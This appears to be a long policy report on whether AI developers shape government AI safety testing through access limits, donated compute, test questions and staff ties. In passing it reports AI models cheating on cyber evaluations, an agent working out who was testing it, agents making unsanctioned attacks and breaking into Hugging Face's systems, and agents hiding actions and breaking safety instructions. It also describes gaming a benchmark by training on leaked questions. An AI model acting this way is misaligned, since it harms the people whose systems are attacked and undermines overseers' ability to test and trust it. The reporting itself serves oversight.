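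AISI has also published findings about faults shared by many models. In July it reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and in February it described an automated method of defeating the best-defended systems. General findings like these are less risky to publish, because no single developer has much reason to take offence. Critics could test whether AISI prefers them by comparing how often it names companies when reporting bad results and good ones.

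These reports show that a tester who depends on developers can still publish results that hurt them, which refutes the strongest version of the critics' claim. They don't rule out a weaker version, in which AISI publishes the dramatic faults and holds back the moderate ones, which are less beneficial to publish. A list of published reports is not enough to tell whether this happens.

### Security reasons for limiting access

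Developers have reasons to limit access that are unrelated to influencing a report. Hurel and colleagues set out to map these reasons through three online workshops between October and December 2025 and through individual consultations. In total, they consulted 39 experts from AI companies, testing organisations, government and civil society.

They describe seven kinds of risk. An attacker might steal a model, learn enough about its training to rebuild it, tamper with it, or find ways around its safeguards. Someone might expose sensitive material by accident. The last two are stolen login details and access that stays open after a test has ended, and both can make the others worse.

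Meta's experience with LLaMA is the best example of why a developer might refuse to share weights. In February 2023 Meta gave the model to approved outside researchers, and the complete model, including its weights, ended up on a public file-sharing network. A company cannot recall a model once that happens. British officials who asked developers for weights that same year were asking them to take this risk, which could explain the developers' refusal without any sinister motive.

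Developers also have a security reason to limit queries. Someone who sends a model enough questions can use the answers to train a copy, a method called distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have done this with OpenAI's models. Developers would normally watch for distillation by checking their logs, but companies have agreed not to keep logs of AISI's tests. A cap on queries is a cruder protection that works without logs. Keeping the tests secret may therefore have made companies more inclined to limit the number of queries.

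Developers have reason to worry about AISI's security. Besides the incident with Mythos 5, AISI found in April 2026 that an AI agent in one of its closed test environments could identify the institute by name and infer who was operating it. On 1 October, AISI described changes it had made to secure its evaluations and said that work remained. A developer might reasonably ask for better protection before handing over its next model, though Anthropic's announcement about Mythos 5.1 mentioned only the US government.

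RUSI's analysis should be applied here with some care. Google supported the project and AI companies took part in the workshops, so developers got a sympathetic hearing for their worries. The report covers testing companies and independent researchers but not government regulators. A government institute may guard a model better than a small company would, but it is also a more attractive target for foreign spies. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical and that many of their examples did not involve outside testers. They want to keep outside access, with protections that match the danger of each kind, and they argue that developers' caution now leaves evaluators without information they need.

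A useful way to judge a developer's reasons for limiting access is to check whether each limit reduces the risk cited for it. Fear of theft justifies keeping the weights on the company's own servers. It is a poor reason to allow four days of testing there when the tester asked for 14, since the weights are no easier to copy on the last day than on the first. The risk from stolen login details grows over time, but the company can change those details during the test. If a developer says that security requires a short test, AISI could ask which of the seven risks grows over time, and whether testing on the company's premises would remove it.

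Some sound security precautions will weaken the findings. Ending access as soon as a test finishes protects the model from anyone who later steals the tester's password, but it also stops the tester from checking a surprising result or repeating the test with a new method. A developer could reduce this problem by keeping the exact version it supplied and restoring access on request.

### Which limits changed a finding

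Withheld models are the clearest proof that limits on access narrowed what AISI could find. AISI could not report on Mythos 5.1 before its release because it did not have the model. This left a gap in the findings rather than an error, and a government at least knows the gap exists.

AISI has shown that caps on computing change the ability it measures, but nobody has shown that a cap imposed by a developer made AISI miss something. Short testing periods, small numbers of queries, missing documents and companies' comments on drafts might also affect the findings, but this has not been shown. Removing safeguards helped the testing, because OpenAI's cooperation let AISI discover more than an ordinary customer could.

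Few of the limits AISI listed for Zero Energy came from OpenAI. AISI designed a range without defenders or cloud systems and made the configuration error. A better-funded or luckier institute could have avoided these problems with the same access to the model.

| Limit | What is known so far | Comparison that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld model | AISI had no early findings on Mythos 5.1 | Test the model later and ask which faults an early test could have caught |
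| Cap on computing per attempt | Higher caps change measured ability | Rerun GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy with a larger budget |
| Cap on the number of queries | A smaller test supports a weaker claim | Repeat a clean test with ten times as many independent queries |
| Safeguards left on | AISI ran Zero Energy only with cyber safeguards off | Run the same attack both ways |
| Missing internal documents | Testers and developers believe the documents help | Give them to one of two equally skilled teams |
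| Developer's review of drafts | Anthropic redacted another evaluator's work, according to Liam Byrne | Compare the drafts with the published report |

Most of these comparisons need a developer's permission, which is a problem for a study of whether needing that permission distorts results. AISI could avoid this by using an open-weight model, which it would fully control. It has already measured the hacking skills of two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. One team could test a model as an outsider usually would, with four days, 3,000 queries and no access to the model's internals. Another could have the weights and two months. Any serious faults that only the second team found would show AISI what testers miss under those restrictions. AISI could then relax the restrictions one at a time to learn whether the query limit, the time limit or the lack of access to the weights made the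 difference.

Part of the result might not apply to closed models. Open-weight models lack the account bans and conversation filters that a company runs on its own servers, so the experiment would reveal little about tests of those safeguards. It would reveal more about tests of dangerous abilities, and AISI could show the results to any developer that offers it four days of access.

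## Whether donated compute and tools shape the research

A developer that limits access to its model affects one particular test, but donated computing can influence what researchers choose to study by making some projects cheaper than others. Donated test questions raise a separate concern because they let a company with an interest in the results help write the test.

### What a compute credit buys

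Researchers spend cloud credits on chip time and storage at the donor's prices, and the credits often expire. Model credits pay for the text that the donor's model processes and generates.

Donors normally announce credits at their list price, which can differ greatly from what the credits cost the donor and what they are worth to the recipient. Suppose a cloud company gives a university credits with a list price of £1 million, and the researchers use £700,000 of them before the rest expire. If the company spends 30p running otherwise idle machines for every £1 it charges, the gift costs it £210,000. The cost would be higher if the machines were busy, because the donated hours would displace paying customers. If a competitor would have sold the same computing for 60% of the donor's price, the researchers have saved £420,000. The model credits offered to Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab are hard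 to value for the same reasons.

A team with free credits for Amazon's cloud will probably store its data there and write its software around Amazon's tools. When the credits run out, it has to pay Amazon or spend weeks moving its data and software elsewhere.

Researchers studying how Claude behaves need access to Claude, but those with broader questions can often use an open-weight model on public computers if they accept that it is somewhat behind the leading closed models. The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro had cyber skills similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Most academic researchers could work with that delay, but an institute that has to warn ministers about next month's model could not.

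### Who backs the Alignment Project

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what people intend and remain under human control. In July 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for this research, with over £15 million. In February 2026 it announced the first 60 grants and new backers who raised the total to £27 million, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

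OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) in cash, which is a fifth of the total and nearly half of the £12 million in new funding. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, supplies computing. The British government's press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), credits Microsoft and others with "additional support" but does not specify what kind.

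| Backer | Form of support | Value in the February 2026 announcements |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Cash | £5.6 million |
| Amazon Web Services | Cloud computing | Not given |
| Microsoft | Not specified | Not given |
| Anthropic | Not specified | Not given |
| British, Canadian and Australian public bodies and research institutes | Not itemised | Not given |
| Philanthropic funders and investors, including Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures | Not itemised; Renaissance Philanthropy also helps administer OpenAI's grant | Not given |

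The application page, *The Alignment Project*, listed "dedicated compute resources" from AWS for researchers, without giving a price, and investment from private funders for commercial projects. The February announcements do not specify whether the £27 million includes computing at list price, so it is unclear how much of the total a research team could spend on salaries. AISI could clarify this by publishing each backer's cash and credits separately, along with how much credit researchers used.

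The fund supports outside research and does not test its donors' models, so even a badly skewed choice of projects would not change AISI's findings about those models. It could affect later evaluations, however, because evaluators borrow methods from researchers.

### Who chose the projects

AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It assessed them for relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness and the strength of the team, and shortlisted 101. Shortlisted applicants had about four weeks to improve their proposals with help from a "research sponsor". Expert reviewers and a moderation board then judged the full proposals. Grants went to 59% of the shortlisted applications, or about one in 13 of all applications.

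OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money does not create a new selection process "nor influence the existing process". A donor has reason to say this, but the dates support it. AISI planned to tell first-round applicants its decisions in November 2025, three months before OpenAI announced its grant. OpenAI said the grant would pay for more projects that had already passed review. OpenAI and AISI may have been talking before the announcement, but people who applied in September could hardly have written their proposals to please a donor that had not yet joined.

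The money still affected how many projects won funding. If the first 60 shared the whole £27 million, the average grant would be £450,000, and OpenAI's contribution would cover about 12 grants. Those would go to the projects nearest the cut-off, because extra money lets a fund go further down its reviewers' list, whatever the next project is about.

Two clauses on the application page give backers a more direct role. Grants typically run from £50,000 to £1 million, but "coalition partners may consider funding higher value projects". For-profit applicants also face extra terms that depend on what the funding partners require. Either clause would let a company influence particular awards without changing AISI's ordinary procedure. Publishing the extra terms and naming the backer of any award above £1 million would show whether a company had done so.

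The Alignment Project's expert advisers "guide the direction and research focus". One of them works at Google DeepMind, and another, Yoshua Bengio, founded a nonprofit that won a grant.

### How credits could tilt the choice

Donated computing credits can shift funding towards some subjects even if the donor never expresses a preference. Suppose reviewers rate two kinds of proposal equally and each project costs £400,000. An economics project spends everything on salaries, while a machine-learning project spends half on computing. If credits cover the computing, the machine-learning project needs only £200,000 in cash. A fund manager with £2 million in cash can then support five economics projects or ten machine-learning projects, and will be tempted to choose machine learning.

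Donated compute does not seem to have pulled the Alignment Project's first grants strongly toward research that needs a lot of it. The grants include work in mathematics, economics and cognitive science, where many researchers need little computing. One team, led by economists at Yale and MIT, is designing rules and incentives for AI systems. Another, at Stanford, will test a new training method at a scale that probably does need a lot of chip time. But AISI picked these examples to show the fund's range, so they are a poor guide to the other projects.

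OpenAI says that leading developers are well placed to do research that needs the newest models and heavy computing, and that independent teams should explore conceptual and theoretical ideas. A critic could also object that outsiders would then work on theory while the companies studied their own products. But each side may be most useful in that role, and the fund has backed work that fits poorly with its donors' plans. Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, is building a system called Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, while OpenAI and Anthropic are selling agents that act on their own.

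Some donors suggest topics. In August 2026 Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, offered researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for Tinker, its service for adapting models. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) lists directions the company finds promising, such as making open-weight models better at cyber defence without an equal gain in their ability to attack. Applicants may propose other ideas, but the credits are for safety research on open-weight models, and the company had just released two of those. The research may well be valuable to everyone, but the company could also use it, and the work would be done on a service the company sells. A safety researcher who wanted to interview the company's staff or study a closed model would gain little.

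### Public computers and mixed pools

AISI has priority access to publicly owned computers, so no company can withdraw them or favour one use of them over another, though ministers can do both. The £1.5 billion figure for the shared programmes does not show how many hours of computing time AISI gets or how long it waits for them.

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource is a programme of the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of the basic science in the United States. Its pilot began in 2024 and pooled computing, data, models and tools from public bodies and companies. According to NSF, the pilot has supported over 800 research projects and has had more than 25 private-sector partners, including nonprofits. Like the Alignment Project, it supports research and does not judge its donors' products.

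A mixed pool gives researchers access to company models that a public computer cannot offer, and lets them continue their work if one company leaves. A scientist whose subject no company likes can ask for time on a university machine. This protection depends on how much of the pool is public, and NSF's announcement does not list what each company contributed. If companies supplied nine-tenths of the useful chips, the scientist could wait a long time for a university machine.

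A donor's influence on research also depends on whether researchers deal with it directly. NSF is setting up a permanent operations center, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center with its counterpart at the University of Texas, to run the application portal and coordinate the suppliers. If the center's staff assign projects to machines, suppliers will have less opportunity to favour a topic than if researchers applied to them directly. Applicants to AISI's fund similarly deal with AISI rather than AWS.

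### Scale AI's chemistry test

Test questions can affect a finding much more directly than computing power can. The best recent example is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions published in October 2026. It measures whether AI models help with requests that could serve either legitimate research or weapons development. The company Scale AI developed it under a cooperative research agreement it signed with the US testing center in February 2025.

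Scale and the government divided the work. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). CAISSI and other government specialists advised on the scope and on how to classify the questions. Chemistry experts, most with advanced degrees, wrote the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked each one before it was included (Sehwag, *Introducing DualChem*, 2026). Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, did not say who employed the reviewers or whether CAISSI had checked the individual questions and answers.

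CAISSI could have written such a test itself. If each question took ten hours of expert work at $150 an hour, 600 questions would cost $900,000, nearly a tenth of the center's appropriation. The center therefore relies on Scale mostly because of cost, whereas it would need a developer to provide access to an unreleased model whatever its budget.

Scale's commercial ties are the reason for concern. Its data business helps leading AI laboratories "train, test, and improve" their models, according to Scale AI (2026). Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the company and is also a customer. Estrada (2026) notes in *Meta-backed Scale AI hires former Spotify CFO Paul Vogel* that Alexandr Wang, Scale's chair and former chief executive, is now Meta's chief AI officer. Meta therefore owns nearly half of a company that supplies test questions to the government, which may want to test Meta's models.

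This is less alarming because Meta's shares carry no votes and the agreement with the testing center predates Meta's investment. Scale's interim chief executive also said in July 2025 that Meta had "no preferential access", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup’s Independence After Meta Deal* (2025). But such promises may not have satisfied competitors. OpenAI was already phasing out its work with Scale, Metz reported in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (2025).

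The questions are the most sensitive part. Fenkell said that Scale had kept them out of circulation so that models could not have seen them before. That leaves open whether Scale, CAISSI or both hold them. A developer that obtained the questions could train its model to refuse those 600 requests while still answering similar ones, which would make the model look safer than it was. Even without a leak, training data that Scale's chemists produce for a customer might closely resemble the test. The simplest protection would be for CAISSI to keep some questions that nobody at Scale had seen and compare each model's results on the two sets.

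The published results reflect poorly on the industry, which suggests that Scale was not mainly concerned with flattering its customers. Scale tested more than 30 models, which answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average, while the best reached about 67%. With help from a model, people with a bachelor's degree in chemistry raised their scores from around 32% to around 48%. Models often identified a question as potentially dangerous and answered it anyway.

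But Scale also has an interest in alarming results, because it sells tests and such results make more tests seem necessary. Fenkell told FedScoop that Scale could "easily go build this over and over again" in any field the government cares about. Neither interest shows that the results are wrong. An independent team of chemists could re-mark a random sample of answers, and CAISSI could compare the ranking of Meta's models on DualChem with their ranking on tests that Scale had no part in.

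Another weakness of the original agreement was that developers could withhold poor results. In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute chose Scale AI as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on its behalf, according to FedScoop. Scale said when it announced the arrangement that developers could test with it and then decide whether to share the results with the government. If ten developers took a test and only the six with good scores shared them, officials would get accurate results but an inflated impression of how the ten performed. However, Scale publishes many results on its own initiative, including more than 450 evaluations in 2025, so a developer cannot always keep a poor score private.

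Developers also help write tests directly. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the company's work with the American center to build shared datasets and procedures for assessing risks in advanced AI. Microsoft also builds models and has agreed to let the center test them. Its engineers know a lot about how AI systems fail, and an evaluation method is still useful when a developer knows it, but secret questions are useless for testing a developer that has seen them. The center could use Microsoft's methods to test every developer and withhold from Microsoft the questions it uses on the company's own models.

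### Evidence that resources change what researchers study

In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) studied 650 notable AI models to learn how computing power affects who does which research. In the early 2010s, academic laboratories built about 65% of the models that used the most computing for their time. By the early 2020s, they built about 10%.

They then examined about 1.2 million publications from 2012 to 2021 in the 25 largest subfields of machine learning. Where words such as "GPU" and "large-scale" became 10% more common in the summaries of papers, the share of papers by purely academic teams fell by 1.73%, and by 2.76% in language modelling. Academics seem to have moved away from subjects they could not afford, although their share would also have fallen if they had stayed put while companies moved in.

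Besiroglu and colleagues also tracked research on BERT, a language model that Google released for anyone to use in 2018. The number of papers about BERT and its relatives at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. A free model from a company can evidently attract a lot of research, though BERT was also very good, which may explain some of the interest. By 2021 it still featured in only about 3% of the conference's papers. Google did not choose the researchers' questions, and many researchers looked for the model's faults.

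This evidence makes it likely that donated resources affect what people study, but it does not measure the effect of credits given through a public body, where officials and reviewers choose the projects. Measuring that effect would require comparing the projects a fund supported with those it rejected. Outsiders cannot do this from AISI's announcement of the Alignment Project's grants, which links to a full list of winners but gives only totals for the 740 or more unsuccessful applications.

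A proper study would need every application, its reviewers' scores, the compute requested and the final decision. Researchers who did not know the decisions would label each proposal by subject and by whether its results might embarrass a donor. They could then test whether AISI was less likely to fund the potentially embarrassing proposals than others with the same scores.

A single funding round would include too few proposals to reveal a small bias. Suppose 20 of the 101 shortlisted proposals were awkward for a donor. With no bias, AISI would fund about 12 of them. If it funded ten, chance could easily explain the difference. Bias would become a serious explanation only if the number fell to about seven.

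Studying rejected proposals would also miss the ones that researchers never wrote. Researchers who expect OpenAI's backing to count against a study of OpenAI may not apply, and those who need a million pounds' worth of compute may design their study around whichever cloud is free. An anonymous survey of applicants could cover what they had changed or dropped. An outside researcher could also compare the fund's first and second rounds, because first-round applicants applied before OpenAI and Microsoft became backers, while second-round applicants could know of their support. If proposals to examine those companies' models became rarer in the second round, but not in similar funds without corporate donors, the donations would be a likely cause. AISI has the applications and could let the researcher read them in confidence.

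## Whether industry staff and volunteer experts shape the conclusions

People from industry run the tests and write the reports, so they can affect a public body's conclusions more directly than donated computers or test questions can. Their incentives differ, though critics often group them together as insiders.

Secondees and unpaid advisers may still work for a developer. Former employees of a developer may still own shares in it, and officials who have never worked in the industry may hope to get a job there.

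| Relationship | Who pays during the public work | Financial interest that may remain | Possible future reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondee | The company, the public body or both | Salary, bonus and shares in the company | Promotion on return |
| Former employee | The public body | Any shares not yet sold | A new job at the old company |
| Official who later joins a company | The public body | Often none before the move | The job itself |
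| Unpaid adviser | The adviser's main employer, which may be a developer | Salary, shares or research grants | Contracts, grants or promotion |

Shares can matter much more than salary. In May 2026 The Star reported that Anthropic could soon be worth $900 billion, up from about $4 billion at the start of 2023. If the company had issued no new shares since then, a stake worth $20,000 at the start of 2023 would grow to $4.5 million, about 23 years' pay at AISI's top rate. New shares would reduce that considerably, but a former employee who kept her stake could still have more to lose from a damaging report than a secondee who owned no shares. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, sold his Anthropic stake after he joined.

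### Secondees

There is no documented case of a developer lending an employee to AISI or the American center. Neither body seems to publish a register of secondees, so a few short loans may have gone unreported. AISI could settle the matter by publishing how many staff it has on loan each year, who employs them and who pays them. For now, secondment is the weakest part of the case that company staff distort AI testing, because critics have no known example.

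However, private money has paid for government AI policy staff. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes arrangements that Politico uncovered at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic initiative of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, indirectly paid the salary of one official, Marc Aidinoff, while he worked at the office, and had similar arrangements for others. The office's lawyers urged another staff member to withdraw from a fellowship that Schmidt Futures funded.

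Eric Schmidt, who had large investments in AI, funded part of these officials' income while they worked for an office that advises the president on technology. Their office did not test AI models. Schmidt Futures does not build them, so a register that listed only secondees from developers would omit these officials.

### Former employees

Jade Leung and Geoffrey Irving both worked at OpenAI before taking senior technical jobs at AISI, and Irving had also worked at Google DeepMind. In 2024, the American institute appointed Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, as its head of AI safety.

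People worried about this kind of hiring before AISI had tested anything. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) presented an investigation by The Citizens of the team that became AISI. The investigators looked at members' backgrounds and concluded that private interests might unduly influence the team. Backgrounds are a reasonable basis for a warning, but they cannot show how people will behave in the job.

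There is now some evidence of how they behaved. Having Leung, a former OpenAI employee, in one of its most senior technical jobs did not stop AISI from publishing an unflattering report on 28 September 2026 about unsanctioned attacks by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Leung was still chief technology officer then, since she was due to step back at the end of that month, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

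One report cannot rule out milder favouritism. AISI could test for it cheaply by asking staff to rate the seriousness of failures in transcripts from several companies' models, with only half the raters seeing the developer's name. If former OpenAI staff rated OpenAI's failures as less serious only when they could see the name, loyalty to their former employer would be the likely reason. The experiment would not detect an outlook shared by staff from all the companies.

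The US government fired its center's director in April 2026, days after hiring him. This would be evidence of company influence only if a company had asked for the firing, and the account that ABC News carried does not suggest that one did.

### Officials who leave for a company

Elizabeth Kelly was the first director of the US AI Safety Institute and led it when it signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. She left in early 2025 and joined Anthropic. Nothing in the public record suggests that she favored Anthropic as director, but outsiders may still wonder, because she had negotiated with the company she later joined.

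Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI as prime minister, also joined Anthropic as a paid part-time adviser. Britain's Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which reviewed former ministers' new jobs, examined the move in *Business Appointment Application* (2025). Sunak had met Anthropic once in office, at a roundtable with other companies, and the Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made specifically about the company. The committee therefore did not think anyone could reasonably see the job as a reward, though it accepted that his policies might have benefited a company like Anthropic.

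The committee barred Sunak from lobbying the British government for Anthropic, or advising the company on British government contracts, until July 2026, two years after he left office. He said he would give the pay to a charity he and his wife had founded.

A future job can influence an official only if he thinks about it while in office. Sunak told the committee that Anthropic approached him after he stepped down as leader of the opposition, which makes a bargain in 2023 very unlikely. An official could also be influenced by a general belief that AI companies reward friendly politicians, which would be harder to detect because it requires no meeting and leaves no record.

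Some careers do not fit the table. Matt Clifford took a role at Anthropic while still chairing a British innovation agency, and Anthropic says he will recuse himself from matters involving the company (Figueiredo, 2026, *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*). Leung became AISI's vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution, which is not a developer.

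### The National Security Commission on AI

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which no longer exists, is the best case for studying company influence on expert advice, because company executives sat on it and a court later opened its records. Congress created it in August 2018 to recommend how the United States should advance AI for security and defence.

Four of the commission's 15 members had senior jobs at companies with a large stake in its advice: Safra Catz, chief executive of Oracle; Eric Horvitz, director of Microsoft Research Labs; Andy Jassy, then head of Amazon Web Services; and Andrew Moore, head of AI at Google Cloud. Schmidt, the chair, had run Google and chaired its parent company. These five held a third of the seats. This list comes from EPIC, a privacy group that sued the commission and wanted it to recommend stricter rules.

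The government withheld all 38 pages of Schmidt's financial disclosure. Winters, a lawyer at EPIC, listed some of the interests that were public. Schmidt was an early investor in Rebellion Defense, which builds AI for the military. He also invested in Abacus.AI and owned 20% of the hedge fund D.E. Shaw. But Winters compiled the list in April 2022, six months after the commission closed, so it does not show what Schmidt owned when he voted.

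The Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry* also reported that in 2019, while Schmidt chaired the commission and warned about China's use of AI, his private foundation made a $17 million investment, which it listed among his links to the Chinese industry. If that investment depended on Chinese companies, the commission's tough line on China could have cost him money. A list of investments shows that someone had a stake, but it does not always show which conclusions that stake would lead him to favor.

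The commission approved its final report on 1 March 2021, and *Joint Written Testimony* (Schmidt, Work and colleagues, 2021) presented its recommendations to Congress eleven days later. The commission wanted federal spending on AI research outside defence to reach $32 billion a year by 2026 and the armed forces to adopt AI faster. It also backed a national pool of computing for researchers, the idea behind the resource that NSF now runs. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle sell cloud computing to governments and could expect business from such plans. In 2021 the commission said its work had inspired hundreds of bills.

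According to the Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act*, Schmidt and his proxies played a major part in shaping the law that subsidised American chipmaking, which could benefit companies he had invested in.

These recommendations fit Congress's instruction to the commission to work out how to "advance the development" of AI, though they may also reflect the executives' interests. A commission of professors with the same instructions would probably have asked for more research money too, partly because professors would receive some of it. The report also proposed risk assessments for the government's own use of AI and an independent auditor for AI systems. EPIC mainly complained that the report recommended no binding limits on AI and no ban on autonomous weapons. Those omissions suited both companies that sell to the military and the Defense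 Department, which opposed a ban for its own reasons.

The commission met in private for its first year. EPIC requested its records, did not receive them and sued in September 2019. That December, Judge Trevor McFadden ruled that the commission was an agency under the Freedom of Information Act and had to release records on request. In June 2020, he rejected the commission's argument that it could not be subject to both that law and the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The commission therefore also had to announce its meetings, open them to the public and publish records while its work was under way.

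The commission released records to EPIC in 14 batches, including emails from all five members with ties to big companies. Internal documents like these could show whether an executive changed a draft, and one exchange in the first batch comes close. It concerns footnote 179 of the commission's interim report, which sharply criticised the European Union law restricting what companies such as Google can do with personal data. But the commission blacked out the names of the people writing, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company executive, a staff member or somebody else was responsible for the footnote.

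EPIC's catalogue of the records lists no recusals. The minutes may contain some, but someone would have to search the files to learn whether Jassy, for example, stepped aside when the commission discussed cloud computing. Recusal would have been awkward anyway, because the whole commission was about AI and an executive who withdrew from every subject that affected his employer would have missed most of the work.

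The executives certainly had influence, because they had votes and took part in drafting, but it is still unproven that they changed the recommendations. A researcher could use the released files to check which passages changed between drafts after the five members commented, and whether the changes favoured their companies. The redactions would make this harder but not impossible.

### Drafting the EU's code

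The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI combined volunteers and companies differently. Thirteen independent experts chaired or vice-chaired its four working groups and wrote the text. Nearly a thousand participants from companies, universities and civil society could comment on it. Developers also attended separate workshops with the chairs.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, called this privileged access in *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025). Developers could explain their objections to a chair in person, while most other participants had to send written comments or ask questions in large online meetings. The European Commission had a practical reason to hold the workshops, since the code would bind only developers that chose to sign it, and they knew best which measures they could carry out.

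The Commission published several drafts, so outsiders can see some of what changed. Early drafts put large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that every signatory had to assess. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of further risks to consider. The final version, in July, required signatories to assess four other risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

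Developers may have won that change, since it saved them work. The chairs may also have decided that discrimination did not fit the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, or that specialists in catastrophic risk had the better arguments. The final code still required signatories to give outside evaluators free access to their models, and Meta refused to sign it, which suggests that developers did not control the drafting. The chairs' notes from the workshops would be better evidence than the drafts, because they could show which changes followed a developer's request and which requests the chairs turned down.

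### The UN scientific panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also depends on experts who have other jobs. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026 from more than 2,600 applicants. The members are unpaid, according to Citizen Portal's summary of a press briefing. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists five who work for large companies that develop or sell AI: Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank. None of the biographies lists a current job at OpenAI or Anthropic.

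Company employees hold about an eighth of the seats. The UN's separate AI for Good Global Commission is much closer to industry, with Jassy and an Anthropic co-founder among its members, as Common Dreams reported.

On 21 September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*. The panel blamed neglect of basic cybersecurity practices for an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do.

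Google DeepMind and Meta compete with OpenAI, so their employees on the panel had no obvious reason to defend OpenAI's security. The criticism of training methods is better evidence of the panel's independence, because both companies use similar methods. If the company members tried to soften the brief, they had little success.

Four days later, Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest.

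Ties to donors create different incentives from a job at Meta. Suppose an investor owns shares in Anthropic and funds a university laboratory that studies AI risks. A professor there needs the investor's next grant, but her income does not rise with Anthropic's share price. The investor may even be paying her to find dangers in AI. Critics of company ties expect an employee to play down her employer's risks, while critics of philanthropic ties often expect a grant-holder to stress the catastrophic risks that interest her donor. The September brief is fairly good evidence against the first suspicion, but little evidence against the second.

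Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) had raised a version of the second suspicion in July, in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. They asked why the panel's first report gave so much space to the most advanced AI and catastrophic risk, and so little to harms from existing systems. These priorities matched the research of some of the panel's most prominent members. They did not doubt those members' integrity and said they had no evidence of capture. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

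Tucker and colleagues also found that the panel had named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but had not disclosed how much each gave, on what conditions, or how much of the support was in kind. The panel had not published its members' declarations of interest either. They pointed out that its report warned about developers assessing their own systems but then relied heavily on developers' evidence. The panel would still depend on that evidence even if every member were a professor with no outside income.

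The UN defends the panel in general terms in its *FAQ*, which predates Ahmed's article and so does not answer his specific claims. The *FAQ* says that members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict, and that the panel's findings do not need the UN's approval. António Guterres, the secretary-general, also told members in published remarks that their assessments should be independent of any government, company or institution.

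These rules give good reason to doubt that UN officials dictate the findings. They are less reassuring about donors, because readers cannot check declarations they have not seen. The EU has a stricter rule for its own scientific panel, banning ties to AI providers. The ban covers jobs and any contract that could affect an expert's independence, according to the European Commission's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025). It would probably exclude the five company employees on the UN panel, but might not exclude a professor with a grant from an investor in Anthropic.

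### What studies of staff movement found

AI oversight is so new that there are few careers to study. Economists have studied what happens when officials leave older agencies for the industries they dealt with, and their results differ.

The most worrying evidence comes from the US patent office. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann matched examiners' decisions on patent applications with the examiners' later jobs, many of which were at firms that file applications for inventors. Examiners granted about 13% to 18% more patents to the firms that later hired them. With a 15% increase, an examiner who would normally approve 60 of a firm's 100 applications would approve 69.

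Much of the leniency extended to other firms that might have hired the examiners, and it was strongest in years when firms were recruiting. The patents the examiners granted were also of lower quality, judging by how often later patents cited them. This is good evidence that the hope of a job changed decisions, rather than that the examiners happened to join firms that submitted better applications.

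By contrast, lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who later joined law firms that defend companies against it had generally been tougher than their colleagues. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues studied 336 of the commission's lawyers, who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. The cases handled by those who later joined defence firms recovered a larger share of investors' losses, and more often named the chief executive as a defendant or came with criminal proceedings. The exception was Washington, where there was some evidence that lawyers went easier on defendants before leaving.

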